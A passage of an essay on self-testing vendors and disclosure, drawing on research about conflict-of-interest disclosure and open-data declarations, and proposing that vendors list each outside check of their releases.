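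Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest felt freer to exaggerate, or exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted. These advisers had no reputation or future customers to lose, so the result may apply less to vendors. In later experiments, advisers who could refuse a conflict often did so when they would have to disclose it. A builder testing its own product can't refuse the conflict. Disclosing that the builder ran the tests is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

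Openness can raise trust before anyone has checked the data. Hyunjin Song, David Markowitz and Samuel Taylor reported in 2022 that open practices increased trust in research among both academics and the public. Some of that trust is reasonable, because a builder with something to hide has more to lose by publishing its data. But in the articles that Hamilton and colleagues reviewed, declarations of public data were about four times as common as data that was actually public, so a reader who relies on the declaration alone will often be trusting data that isn't available.

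A vendor can help by listing each outside check of its release, with the checker's name, the date, the version and what the checker reran. If nobody has checked it, the vendor can write "data public, not yet checked by anyone outside the company". That would probably attract fewer customers than "fully open and reproducible", but it would give customers the information they need.
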